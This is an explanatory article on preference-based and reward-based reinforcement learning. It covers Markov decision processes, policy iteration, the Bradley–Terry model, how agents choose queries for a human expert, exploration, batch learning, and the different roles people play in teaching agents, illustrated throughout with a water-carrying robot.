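# Preference-Based and Reward-Based Reinforcement Learning: The Training Loop and the Role of the Expert

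## Agents, policies, rewards and preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, taking actions, observing what follows and adjusting its behaviour according to feedback. In standard reinforcement learning, the feedback is a number, called the reward, computed from a formula that a designer wrote before training. In preference-based reinforcement learning, an expert instead compares two pieces of the program's behaviour and chooses the better one, and the program learns from a collection of these choices. The expert is usually a person but can be another program. The method began with simulated control tasks and robots, and became widely known through ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022 after training it partly on human comparisons of answers.

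The two approaches share most of their vocabulary, and nearly all of it comes from the standard, numeric version.

### States, actions and returns

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever its actions affect is the *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent chooses an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Physics determines how fast the room warms up, and the thermostat can influence that only through the switch.

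The standard formal description of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define it as a tuple of six items, written here as (S, A, P, r, d₀, γ):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- P gives the *transition probabilities*: P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s.
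- r is the *reward function*: r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s.
- d₀ is the probability distribution over starting states.
- γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, is the *discount factor*, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that, under P, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain any history that still matters. For example, if a delivery robot receives the penalty for a spill only when it arrives, the state must include whether the bucket is still full as well as the robot's position.

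A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent acts. It can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or it can assign probabilities to the actions, in which case π(a | s) is the chance of choosing a in s. When the agent follows a policy for a while, it produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …)

A continuous stretch cut out of a longer trajectory is a *segment*. Chance enters a trajectory in two places, through the policy and through the environment, and the probability of a whole trajectory is the product of all the separate probabilities along the way:

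Pr(τ | π) = d₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The agent can change only the π terms in this product. Everything it learns has to work through them.

The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each weighted by the discount factor:

R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

A reward thus belongs to one step and a return to a whole trajectory. With γ = 1 every step counts in full. With γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value, and the sum stays finite even for a task that never ends. Since the same policy can produce many different trajectories, the quantity that standard reinforcement learning maximises is an average, the *expected return*:

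J(π) = E[R(τ)] = Σ Pr(τ | π) · R(τ), summed over all trajectories τ

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) places this objective under the maximum expected utility principle, a term from rational choice theory. This is a strong commitment because two policies with the same average count as equally good, however differently their good and bad outcomes are spread.

### Evaluating and improving a policy

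Many algorithms reach a good policy by alternating between two operations, *policy evaluation* and *policy improvement*. Evaluation asks how well the present policy does from each state. The answer is the *value function*, V_π(s), the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π from then on. A closely related quantity, the *Q-function* Q_π(s, a), is the expected return of an agent that first takes action a in state s, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π afterwards. One equation ties them together:

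Q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_π(s′), summed over all next states s′

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads.

Improvement then uses these numbers to change the policy. In every state the new policy π′ picks an action with the highest Q-value:

π′(s) = the action a that maximises Q_π(s, a)

An agent can safely change its action in every state at once, using the old policy's values. Taking the new action once and then returning to the old policy π is at least as good as following π throughout, because that is how the new action was chosen. The same comparison holds at the next state, so taking two new actions before returning to π is at least as good as taking one. Repeating this argument shows that following the new policy π′ throughout is at least as good as following π, whatever the starting state. *Mathematical methods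 of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes *policy iteration* as the algorithm that repeats policy evaluation and improvement until the policy stabilises. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a policy that is already greedy for its own exact values is optimal.

The equation for Q requires the transition probabilities, which an agent often does not know, but it can estimate the values by acting. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a way to do this with *roll-outs*. A simulator takes the action under test, follows the current policy for up to a fixed number of steps, and adds up the discounted rewards. The estimate is the average over several such runs. One of their test problems is the mountain car, a standard exercise where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car receives a reward of −1 for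 every step until it is out, so its return is minus the number of steps.

Reward-based algorithms use the numeric reward in the evaluation step. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that many preference-based algorithms keep the cycle of evaluation and improvement but have to evaluate differently, because they have no numbers to add up and pass back along the trajectory.

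### A robot carrying water

Suppose a robot must carry a bucket of water to a kitchen and can choose among three routes. Each step brings a reward of −1. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues describe this kind of scoring as natural in robotics, where each movement brings a penalty and the penalties add up until the robot reaches its goal. Spilling the water brings a further penalty p, which the designer has to choose. The discount factor is 1.

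| Route | Steps | Water | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | spilled | −6 − p |
| B | 12 | dry floor | −12 |
| C | 20 | dry floor | −20 |

Route B has a higher return than A when −12 > −6 − p, that is, when p is above 6. Route C has a higher return than A when −20 > −6 − p, that is, when p is above 14. The penalty does not affect the returns of B and C, so B's return is always 8 higher than C's.

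Policy iteration finishes quickly here because the robot's only real decision is which route to take at the start. Let p be 10 and let the first policy always take route A. Evaluation gives that policy a value of −16, while entering route B gives −12 and entering route C gives −20. Improvement switches the robot to B, the next round finds nothing better, and the algorithm stops. A policy that chose between A and B with a fair coin would have an expected return of −14, halfway between the returns of the two routes. With p = 3, the algorithm still runs correctly, but it settles on route A, with a return of −9, and the robot wets the floor on every trip.

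So the designer's choice of p decides the behaviour, and the best policy changes abruptly from spilling every time at 5.9 to never spilling at 6.1. Wirth and colleagues observe more generally that small changes in the reward can lead to very different learned behaviour. The second threshold, 14, has no visible effect as long as route B is open. A designer who sets p to 10 sees a robot that takes B and keeps the floor dry, and may well conclude that 10 is the right value. If someone then blocks route B, the robot compares −16 with −20 and takes the route that spills.

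The discount factor γ is a second number of the same sort. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the spill happens on the sixth step of route A. Later steps then count for less, which reduces the disadvantage of the long routes and lowers the thresholds for p from 6 and 14 to about 4.2 and 6.9.

The kitchen task doesn't determine what p should be. The mountain car task avoids this difficulty because its reward counts only one thing, whereas the water carrier must weigh time against a wet floor. Medical applications involve the same choice with more at stake. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a model of cancer treatment that assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death. However, a person can often compare the water carrier's routes without having any idea what p should be.

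### What a preference is

A *preference* is a judgement that one item is better than another. The items can be trajectories, single states, or actions available in the same state, and "B ≻ A" means that the expert judges B to be better than A. To define the possible relations exactly, Fürnkranz and colleagues start from a weaker one, "at least as good as", written ⪰. Two items x and y can then stand to each other as follows:

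- *Strict preference*, x ≻ y: x is at least as good as y, and y is not at least as good as x.
- *Indifference*, x ~ y: each is at least as good as the other.
- *Incomparability*, x ⊥ y: neither is at least as good as the other.

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because the expert names no winner in either case. An indifferent expert has weighed two items and found them equal, while an expert who finds them incomparable has no common scale on which to weigh them. For example, suppose an expert cares about both time and dry floors and refuses to trade one for the other. If route A is quicker than routes B and C but spills, the expert cannot rank it against either of them. The expert can still rank B above C if B is quicker and no wetter. These preferences form a *partial order*, in which some pairs have no ranking. Numeric returns always give a *total order*, in which any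 two trajectories can be compared, because any two real numbers can be.

The difference affects what a learner can find. Wirth and Fürnkranz point out in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a partial order may have no single best item, only a set of items that nothing else beats. For the uncompromising expert, that set contains routes A and B, and further learning will not rank one above the other. Many algorithms therefore assume a total order from the start. This brings back one assumption of the numeric reward, that the expert is willing to make the trade.

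Now take an expert who does make it. She watches the robot on routes A and B and answers B ≻ A. She then compares A with C and answers C ≻ A. She never mentions a penalty and may never have thought of one. A learner that knows the form of the return, 1 for each step and an unknown p for a spill, can read each answer as an inequality:

B ≻ A means −12 > −6 − p, so p > 6

C ≻ A means −20 > −6 − p, so p > 14

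Together the answers place p above 14. The second answer would have been enough on its own, since a penalty above 14 is also above 6, which suggests that a learner can gain far more from some comparisons than from others. Wirth and Fürnkranz similarly describe one early algorithm as treating each preference as a constraint on the unknown utility function. A *utility function* is the numeric function that a learner fits to preferences and uses in place of the missing reward. Researchers who train language models usually call it a *reward model*.

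The two answers set no upper limit on p. The learner could find one only if the expert preferred a route with a spill to some other route. For example, if she judged route A better than a dry detour of 40 steps, the learner could infer that p is below 34. Ranking the three routes doesn't require an upper limit, because every p above 14 puts B first, then C, then A. The inference assumes that the expert cares only about steps and spills, that her trade-off between them is fixed, and that she never makes a mistake.

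### When the expert makes mistakes

Real experts do err, and two answers to the same question may contradict each other. Read as strict inequalities, contradictory answers leave no possible value of p at all. The usual remedy is to treat an answer as a matter of probability, and the most common way to do so is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the form that Kaufmann and colleagues give for trajectories, with U for the utility of a trajectory,

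Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(τ₂) − U(τ₁)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two utilities. If they are equal, the exponential is 1 and the expert is equally likely to choose either trajectory. If the utility of τ₁ is higher by 1, the probability of choosing it is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the expert picks the worse trajectory roughly one time in four. At a difference of 2 the probability is about 0.88, and at 5 it is above 0.99. Under this model, errors occur mostly between trajectories with similar utilities. This seems right for many kinds of judgement, but it is an assumption about people.

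If the expert's own p is 15 in the water example, route A is worth −21 to her and route C is worth −20, and she prefers C in about 73 per cent of comparisons. Routes A and B differ by 9, so she will almost never choose the worse one.

The expert's mistakes help the learner estimate p. If she never erred and always answered C ≻ A, the learner could infer only that p is above 14. If she chooses C 73 per cent of the time, the learner can infer a difference of 1, and hence p = 15. This works only if the formula describes her errors correctly and one step is the right unit for them. Wirth and colleagues list a version in which a factor m multiplies the difference and sets how sharply the expert discriminates. With m = 3, a difference of 1 already gives a probability of 0.95. Doubling every utility while halving m leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish larger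 differences in utility from sharper discrimination by the expert. The formula also cannot represent incomparability, because it assigns every trajectory a number.

### How the field got its names

Attempts to teach agents through human judgement are older than the preference-based approach. In TAMER, a method from 2009, people scored an agent's actions as it went along, so the feedback was still numerical. Preference learning developed as a separate part of machine learning concerned with predicting rankings and choices from examples. The two lines of work came together in 2011, when, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. Riad Akrour's group learned to rank whole policies, while Cheng and colleagues learned to rank the actions available in each state and called their paper "a first step" towards joining the two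 fields. In 2012, Fürnkranz and colleagues published the formal framework from which the definitions of preference above come.

In 2013 Wirth and Fürnkranz complained that the field still had no common definition of a preference, or consensus on what to assume about the underlying decision process. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues provided a unified framework that sorted existing algorithms by the kind of comparison the expert makes, what the algorithm learns from it and how the algorithm explores. In the same year Paul Christiano and colleagues trained deep neural networks from comparisons of short clips, including clips of Atari video games. Later writers often cite their paper as the beginning of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, though it used the older name.

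The term RLHF came into use with language models. Researchers began applying the method to text in 2019, and Lambert records that people then also called it "reinforcement learning from human preferences". Kaufmann and colleagues trace the term RLHF to publications from 2021 and 2022, including OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, and say that it first meant the same as preference-based reinforcement learning but has since broadened. In their interpretation, preference-based reinforcement learning covers relative judgements such as comparisons and rankings, while RLHF also includes numerical scores, corrections and comments in ordinary language. They acknowledge that usage remains unsettled, and some other authors use the older term only for methods that learn a policy directly, without an intermediate utility function.

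## The two training loops, step by step

The two training loops begin to differ before the agent takes its first step, in the formal statement of the problem.

### What the agent receives

In the standard Markov decision process, (S, A, P, r, d₀, γ), every step brings the agent a number, r(s, a). Wirth and colleagues define a *Markov decision process with preferences* by removing the reward function r and putting a probability distribution, ρ (rho), in its place:

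(S, A, P, ρ, d₀, γ)

The other five items keep their meaning. For two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂, ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) is the probability that the expert prefers τ₁ when she compares them. This allows for her mistakes. The agent does not know ρ. It has only a set of N answers drawn from it:

ζ = {τᵢ₁ ≻ τᵢ₂, for i = 1 to N}

For example, if the expert prefers route C to route A in 73 per cent of comparisons, ρ(C ≻ A) is 0.73. A single query returns only "C" or "A", and ten repetitions might easily give six or nine votes for C.

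Answers also carry much less information than rewards. A standard agent that walks routes A and B once each receives 18 rewards, one for every step. A preference-based agent receives no rewards while it walks and, if it asks, gets one answer about the pair afterwards. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) notes that such an answer is often a single bit. The answer only compares the two trajectories with each other, and contains no explicit information about the actions in them.

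### When a policy fits the answers

The standard goal is to maximise the expected return J(π). Without rewards there is nothing to average, so Wirth and colleagues begin with the probabilities of trajectories. A policy satisfies the preference τ₁ ≻ τ₂ if

Pr(τ₁ | π) > Pr(τ₂ | π)

In words, the agent must produce the preferred trajectory more often than the *dominated* one, the trajectory that lost the comparison.

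This condition is too weak on its own because the difference between the two probabilities can be tiny. Suppose the expert has said B ≻ A, C ≻ A and B ≻ C, and the robot takes route B on 35 per cent of its trips, C on 33 per cent and A on 32 per cent. This policy satisfies all three preferences, but the robot still wets the floor on almost a third of its trips. The condition can also be impossible to meet. If the expert says C ≻ A on Monday and A ≻ C on Tuesday, no policy satisfies both preferences.

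A stronger goal is to make the difference as large as possible:

maximise Pr(τ₁ | π) − Pr(τ₂ | π)

For the single answer B ≻ A, the difference reaches its maximum of 1 when the robot always takes route B. With several answers, the agent can add the differences up. Write a, b and c for the probabilities of the three routes. The answers B ≻ A and C ≻ A give

(b − a) + (c − a) = b + c − 2a

This sum is 1 for every policy that avoids route A, so all mixtures of B and C are equally good. When the expert adds B ≻ C, the sum becomes 2b − 2a, and the only optimal policy is to always take route B. Contradictory answers now partly cancel instead of ruling out every policy. For example, two answers preferring C to A and one preferring A to C add up to c − a.

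Adding up the differences treats every answer as equally important. Wirth and colleagues allow a separate weight for each answer, and suggest giving the most weight to comparisons among the best trajectories or, where accidents are the main worry, to comparisons that involve high risk. The methods they reviewed all weighted answers equally but asked mostly about good trajectories, which has a similar effect to giving those comparisons more weight.

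The environment causes a further difficulty, since the agent controls only the π terms in the probability of a trajectory. A fourth route, D, might have a last step so slippery that the robot spills the water on six trips out of ten, whatever it does. The expert compares a dry trip along D with a wet one and prefers the dry one, but no policy can make the dry trip more probable than the wet one. The dry trip's probability minus the wet trip's is largest, at zero, when the robot avoids D, even though the expert has never compared D with another route.

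A utility function avoids this problem. An agent that has learned utilities U(τ) from the answers can maximise their average, E[U(τ)], just as a standard agent maximises expected return. The average accounts for the luck on route D, so the agent can compare D with the other routes. Other methods learn a policy directly from the answers or first learn to predict the expert's choices, but the rest of the loop is much the same.

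*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) has two goals: to produce trajectories that the human prefers, and to ask as few questions as possible. To measure the first, researchers often take a task that already has a reward function, hide it from the agent, and let a program answer the queries by comparing the hidden returns. The agent should then achieve a high return without ever seeing the reward. This makes experiments cheap and scores exact, but the simulated expert has a consistent numeric goal, which a person may not have.

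### Around the loop

The two loops look like this when the agent learns a utility function:

```
Standard loop
  act → reward for every step → improve the policy → act again

Preference loop
  act → choose a pair → expert's answer → update the utility function
      → improve the policy → act again
```

Suppose the water-carrying robot starts with a policy that picks a route at random, and knows the form of the return but not the spill penalty p. One pass through the preference loop then goes as follows:

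1. The robot makes several trips under its current policy and stores the trajectories.
2. It selects two of them, say a trip along route A and one along route B.
3. The expert watches both and answers B ≻ A.
4. The robot adds the answer to its earlier ones, of which there are none yet, and fits a utility function to the whole set. Any p above 6 agrees with the answer, and the fitting procedure might settle on 10.
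5. It improves its policy using these utilities, exactly as if they were rewards, and now mostly takes route B.

On the second pass, the robot asks the expert to compare routes A and C, and the expert prefers C (C ≻ A). The robot corrects its utility function by raising its estimate of p above 14, but it still takes route B.

The table sets the two loops side by side. They share the first and last rows and part company in the three between.

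| Step | Who acts | What passes in the standard loop | What passes in the preference loop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Agent and environment | Actions one way, states the other | The same | Simulator or robot time |
| Choose a question | Agent | No such step | A pair of trajectories goes to the expert | Computing time |
| Judge | Reward function or expert | One number for every step | One answer for every pair | Almost nothing for a formula, seconds of attention for a person |
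| Learn what the expert wants | Agent | No such step | Answers turn into utilities | Computing time |
| Improve the policy | Agent | Rewards go into the learning algorithm | Utilities go into the same kind of algorithm | Computing time |

The time people need to judge behaviour limits how much feedback the preference loop can use. The people whom Christiano and colleagues hired took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each one or two seconds long. An agent learning a video game may need thousands of hours of play, which is too much for people to judge in full. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the learned utility function scored the rest.

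The steps can run in parallel, and Christiano and colleagues split them into three simultaneous processes. The first let the agent act and improve its policy, and passed the resulting trajectories to the second. The second picked pairs of segments from those trajectories and sent them to a person, whose answers went to the third. The third fitted the utility function to the answers collected so far and sent the updated utilities back to the first.

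As a result, the agent learns from numbers that change during training, whereas a standard reward function usually stays fixed. A trip worth −16 in the morning may be worth −26 in the afternoon if an answer arrives in between. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose learning algorithms that cope well with a changing reward. They also found that they needed to adjust the strength of the incentive for trying varied actions, because one of their algorithms could otherwise explore too little while the utilities were changing.

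### Choosing what to ask

A preference-based agent gets feedback only on the pairs of trajectories it submits, so it has to choose which pairs to submit, whereas a standard agent never has to choose which of its steps are scored. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of n trajectories, so 4 trajectories give 6 pairs and 100 give 4,950. At four seconds per answer, comparing all 4,950 pairs would take five and a half hours.

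Some early methods nevertheless asked about every pair, which Wirth and colleagues call *exhaustive* querying. Many of these queries are unnecessary if the expert is consistent. The agent can infer B ≻ A from B ≻ C and C ≻ A, and a good sorting procedure can rank 100 trajectories with fewer than 600 comparisons. Finding only the best of the 100 takes 99 comparisons, because the agent can compare each new trajectory with the best one so far. Many methods do something similar, but this approach requires that all trajectories be directly comparable, which usually means that they start in the same state. Otherwise, a robot that starts next to the kitchen will look better than one that starts in the garden, whatever their policies.

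In *greedy* querying, the agent fully optimises its current objective, then submits a trajectory from the finished policy to the expert. This needs few answers but can waste a lot of practice. If the robot's first guess at p is 3, it may spend thousands of trips perfecting a fast, wet run along route A, when one question at the start would have shown that the guess was wrong.

In *interleaved* querying, the agent stops optimising early, asks the expert a question, updates the objective and continues. In Christiano and colleagues' method, and in one by Wirth and others from 2016, the agent asks new questions after each round of policy improvement. This lets the designer set how many trajectories the agent produces per question, and the right ratio depends on the task. In a simulator, producing a trajectory takes very little effort compared with getting an answer. Novoseller and colleagues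 consider the case where a trial takes as much effort as an answer, as can happen when a robot has to practise with a person.

The agent still has to decide which pair to submit. A common approach is to learn several utility functions, called an *ensemble*, and choose pairs on which their predictions differ. Christiano and colleagues trained each function on a different random sample of the answers. They then drew a large number of candidate pairs, predicted the winner of each pair with every function, and sent the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

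In the water example, suppose the robot has heard only B ≻ A and its four utility functions put p at 8, 10, 18 and 20. All four predict that B beats C, so asking about that pair would teach the robot nothing. The first two functions predict that A beats C, and the other two predict that C beats A. Either answer would prove two of the functions wrong, so the robot should ask about A and C.

However, a question can divide the ensemble and still be useless. After hearing C ≻ A, the robot might have four functions with p at 16, 20, 40 and 50. They split evenly on whether route A is better than a dry detour of 40 steps, because the detour wins only if p is above 34. A rule that selects for disagreement therefore favours this question. But all four functions already rank route B first among the available routes, so the answer will refine the robot's estimate of p without changing its behaviour.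 This difficulty also appears in practice. When Christiano and colleagues compared their selection rule with choosing pairs at random, the rule made performance worse on some tasks. They called it a crude approximation and suggested that an agent should ideally choose the question with the highest expected *value of information*, which is the one whose answer it can expect to help it most.

### Exploring the environment and the expert's wishes

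Every reinforcement learning agent has to *explore*, which means trying actions whose results it doesn't yet know, at the risk of doing worse for a while. A preference-based agent has to learn both where its actions lead and whether the expert will like the results.

Exploring the routes does not guarantee exploring the expert's preferences, or the reverse. If the robot has never walked route C, it cannot show C to the expert. But even after walking C a hundred times, it cannot tell whether the expert would choose C if all its questions have been about A and B. Suppose the expert prefers C to B because B passes through a room where a baby is sleeping. If the robot settles on B after the first answer, it will then mostly produce trips along B and ask the expert to compare them with one another.

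Wirth and colleagues found that most methods add some randomness to the policy and assume that this will explore both the environment and the expert's preferences well enough. A few use a separate strategy for each. Trajectories that the expert never sees are still useful, since the agent learns from them how the environment works.

Novoseller and colleagues proposed a more systematic method, *dueling posterior sampling*. The agent maintains two probability distributions, one over how the environment behaves and one over the utilities. It draws an environment and a set of utilities from these distributions and computes the best policy for that pair. It repeats this to get a second policy, runs both, and asks the expert which trajectory is better. While the agent is unsure, the two draws tend to differ, and so do the policies. As evidence accumulates, the draws become more alike and the agent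 increasingly repeats what works.

They judge the method by its *regret*, the total return that the agent loses during training by not following the best policy. Both policies in each comparison count towards this loss, so a bad trajectory adds to the regret even if the comparison is informative. They prove that the average loss per trial eventually approaches zero, and describe this as the first such guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and assumes that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another rises linearly with the difference in their utility. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) consider the method's main weakness to be that its complexity grows exponentially with trajectory length.

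Larger problems need approximations. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains ensembles to predict the reward, the next state, and the long-run value of a state. Before each action, the agent simulates many short sequences of actions and scores each one by its predicted reward and value, plus a bonus for uncertainty in each of the three predictions. It takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, then plans again. The bonuses steer the agent towards situations where it is uncertain about the environment or the expert.

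They tested the agent on ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm exercises such as opening a drawer or hammering a nail. A program with access to the hidden reward answered between 500 and 10,000 queries per task. The agent's success rate, averaged over training, was 76.1 per cent. A version of the same system without the bonuses or the special choice of queries reached 62.6 per cent, and two earlier methods reached 60.8 and 61.6 per cent.

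Removing one component at a time shows which ones produce the gain. Without its rule for choosing questions the agent fell to 69.3 per cent, and without the bonus for uncertainty about the environment it fell to 69.8. Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward hardly mattered, at 75.5. This suggests that the agent explored the expert's wishes mainly through its choice of questions. The rule adds the spread of the ensemble's predictions to their average probability that the first segment will win. It therefore favours pairs in which most of the ensemble predicts one winner and a minority predicts the other, rather than disagreement alone. In a separate test where a simulated cheetah had to run using camera images, a method that did not learn to predict the environment did better than the agent.

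An agent can only choose among the trajectories it has, however well it chooses. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue in *PB²* that a single agent runs out of useful pairs to ask about because its trajectories become more alike as its policy better fits the current utility function. The agent learns less from similar pairs, and people are more likely to judge them inconsistently.

Their remedy is to train three agents on the same utility function. One, the anchor, only maximises utility. The other two also receive a bonus for visiting states from which a separate network, trained for the task, can tell which agent is acting. Each gets this bonus only while its own return is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's, which discourages it from differing merely by performing badly. The expert compares segments from different agents. In the sleeping-baby example, one robot could continue along B while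 another tried C, so the expert would soon see the alternative.

Driss and colleagues also used a simulated expert, and made it answer at random whenever two returns were close. They tested their method on a task where a two-legged figure learns to walk. When returns within 10 per cent counted as close, it reached a return of about 750. QPA, an earlier method that asks about randomly chosen pieces of a single agent's recent behaviour, reached about 400. The two methods performed similarly when the simulated expert made no mistakes, so the benefit came mainly from asking questions that an unreliable expert could answer.

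With very few questions, the results were less consistent. In a small navigation task, three agents scored −211 after 4 answers, against −406 for QPA, but after 10 answers QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 against −127. In a maze task, the three agents had the lowest average of all five methods after 8 answers and the highest after 20. Each average comes from only five training runs, and scores varied widely between runs.

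The same experiments cast doubt on ensembles as a source of variety. Driss and colleagues gave each agent its own utility function from an ensemble, with no bonus for being different. The functions were so similar that the agents performed much like QPA's single agent. An ensemble whose members nearly always agree is also little help in choosing which question to ask.

### Interactive and batch learning

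So far the agent has been able to make new trips and ask new questions at any time, which is called *interactive*, or online, learning. In *batch*, or offline, learning, the agent works from a fixed collection of trajectories and cannot test its policy in the environment. In the simplest case, the expert's answers are fixed too, and the agent goes through the loop once. In an intermediate case, the trajectories are fixed but the agent can still choose which of them the expert compares. Abdelkareem and colleagues use "offline" differently, for methods that reuse stored trajectories while still collecting new ones.

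Batch learning is attractive when practice is dangerous or slow. A hospital could learn from old records without trying out doubtful treatments, and a household robot could learn from recorded trips without risking damage to the home. But if a batch agent's utility function wrongly gives a high value to some behaviour, the agent will finish training with that mistake, because the expert never sees the behaviour and so can't object to it. An interactive agent will start to behave that way during training, and the expert can object when she sees it. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting answers throughout training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting such errors.

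A batch agent therefore depends heavily on a good choice of questions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, studied the intermediate case with a budget of only ten queries per task. Their method trains several utility functions and then, for each of them, a value function, which estimates how well an agent can do from a given state. It looks for the pair of trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that makes the following quantity largest, where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are two of the value functions:

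|(Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁)) − (Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂))|

The first bracket is the difference between the two functions on τ₁, and the second is their difference on τ₂. If one function is 5 points higher than the other on every trajectory, the brackets cancel, as they should, because a constant difference cannot affect any comparison.

Using values instead of rewards avoids the useless question about the 40-step detour. Utility functions with p at 16 and at 40 give route A returns that differ by 24 points, but both give the robot's starting point a value of −12, because an agent that acts well under either of them takes route B. Differences over behaviour that a good policy avoids therefore tend to matter less. The method also discounts future rewards more steeply where the value functions differ widely, so the agent relies less on doubtful predictions.

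On ten Meta-World tasks, this method achieved an average normalised score of 65.3 over five training runs, compared with 57.0 for the best of four alternatives, though one alternative scored much higher at pulling a lever. On six tasks where a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze, the corresponding averages were 56.8 and 52.8, a gap no larger than the reported variation between runs.

Yang and colleagues compared three ways of picking the ten questions on seven Meta-World tasks, keeping the rest of the method the same. The average score was about 58 with random questions, about 57 with questions chosen by ordinary disagreement, and about 83 with questions chosen by their own rule. Most of the gain came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping an object, where the other two rules scored below 30 and theirs scored about 79. The choice of questions made little difference in the task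 of reaching for a target, where all three rules scored between 83 and 88.

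## What the expert does

In preference-based reinforcement learning, the expert only answers the agent's questions about which behavior she prefers. She doesn't write a reward function, demonstrate the task or score individual steps, although experts do these things in other methods.

### Five ways to teach an agent

| Role | What the person must know | When she acts | Can the agent surpass her? |
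|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, who writes the reward | What every outcome is worth in numbers | Before training | Yes, at whatever the formula measures |
| Demonstrator, who performs the task | How to do it well | Usually before training | With difficulty |
| Adviser, who adds hints to a numeric reward | Which actions or places tend to help | Usually during training | Yes, because the reward still decides |
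| Rater, who gives scores | How good a behaviour is on a fixed scale | During training | Yes |
| Comparing expert | Which of two behaviours is better | During training, or beforehand in batch learning | Yes, as long as she can recognise the improvement |

The designer has to define the whole reward function before she sees any behaviour. In the water example, she must assign a value to a wet floor without knowing which routes the robot will find or which of them someone will later block. An expert who compares trips sees what the robot has done, and can object to a spill when it happens.

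A demonstrator performs the task herself, and the agent learns from the recording. In *behavioural cloning*, the simplest version, the agent learns to choose the action that she chose in similar states. This goes wrong when a small mistake takes the agent to a state she never visited. *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024) lists this gap between training and test data as the method's main weakness. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent looks for a reward function that would explain her behaviour and maximises that reward. Wirth and colleagues point out that this method assumes preferences nobody has stated, because it ranks the demonstrated trajectory above all others. Suppose the demonstrator carries the water along route C because she has never noticed route B. The agent would infer C ≻ B, although she would say B ≻ C if she saw both trips.

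Later work suggests that Wirth and colleagues go too far in concluding that inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on the demonstrations, since the agent gets no feedback on its own trajectories. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) builds on D-REX, a method that clones the demonstrator and then mixes random actions into the clone's behaviour. D-REX assumes that more randomness makes a trajectory worse, so it can rank trajectories without asking anyone. A utility function fitted to that ranking can extend past the best demonstration, so the agent may surpass the demonstrator. Liu and colleagues used the ranking as a starting point, then trained with ordinary comparisons. In a simulated maze that the agent saw only as images, an agent trained with 1,000 comparisons alone reached the goal in 4 of 16 test runs.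 Adding ten imperfect demonstrations raised this to 11.

Demonstrations still require someone who can do the task, and Akrour considers them most useful for automating what people already know how to do. Almost anyone can tell which of two attempts by a simulated one-legged robot came closer to a backflip, even though no one can easily show the robot how to do one.

An adviser does not replace the numeric reward. Her hints, which may themselves be preferences, only speed up learning. If she recommends route C to a robot whose reward favours route B, the robot can eventually learn from the reward that B is better.

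Raters are most similar to experts who make comparisons, but their scores seem to contain more information. Scores of 8, 7 and 2 for routes B, C and A give the ranking and also show that A is far behind. An agent can always turn scores into comparisons, but not the reverse. Wirth and colleagues doubt whether people can supply the extra information reliably. A rater who gives route B a 10 has no higher score left if the robot later finds a better route, whereas an expert who makes comparisons can just prefer the new one. Akrour notes that methods differ on whether a high score for a single action describes the immediate reward or everything likely to follow from the action.

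### Comparing actions, states and trajectories

Formally, comparing actions or states is a special case of comparing trajectories. Wirth and colleagues treat a preference between two actions as a preference between two one-step trajectories that start in the same state. They treat a preference for state s₁ over state s₂ as a preference for the best action in s₁ over every action available in s₂. In practice, the three types of comparison divide the work between the expert and the algorithm very differently.

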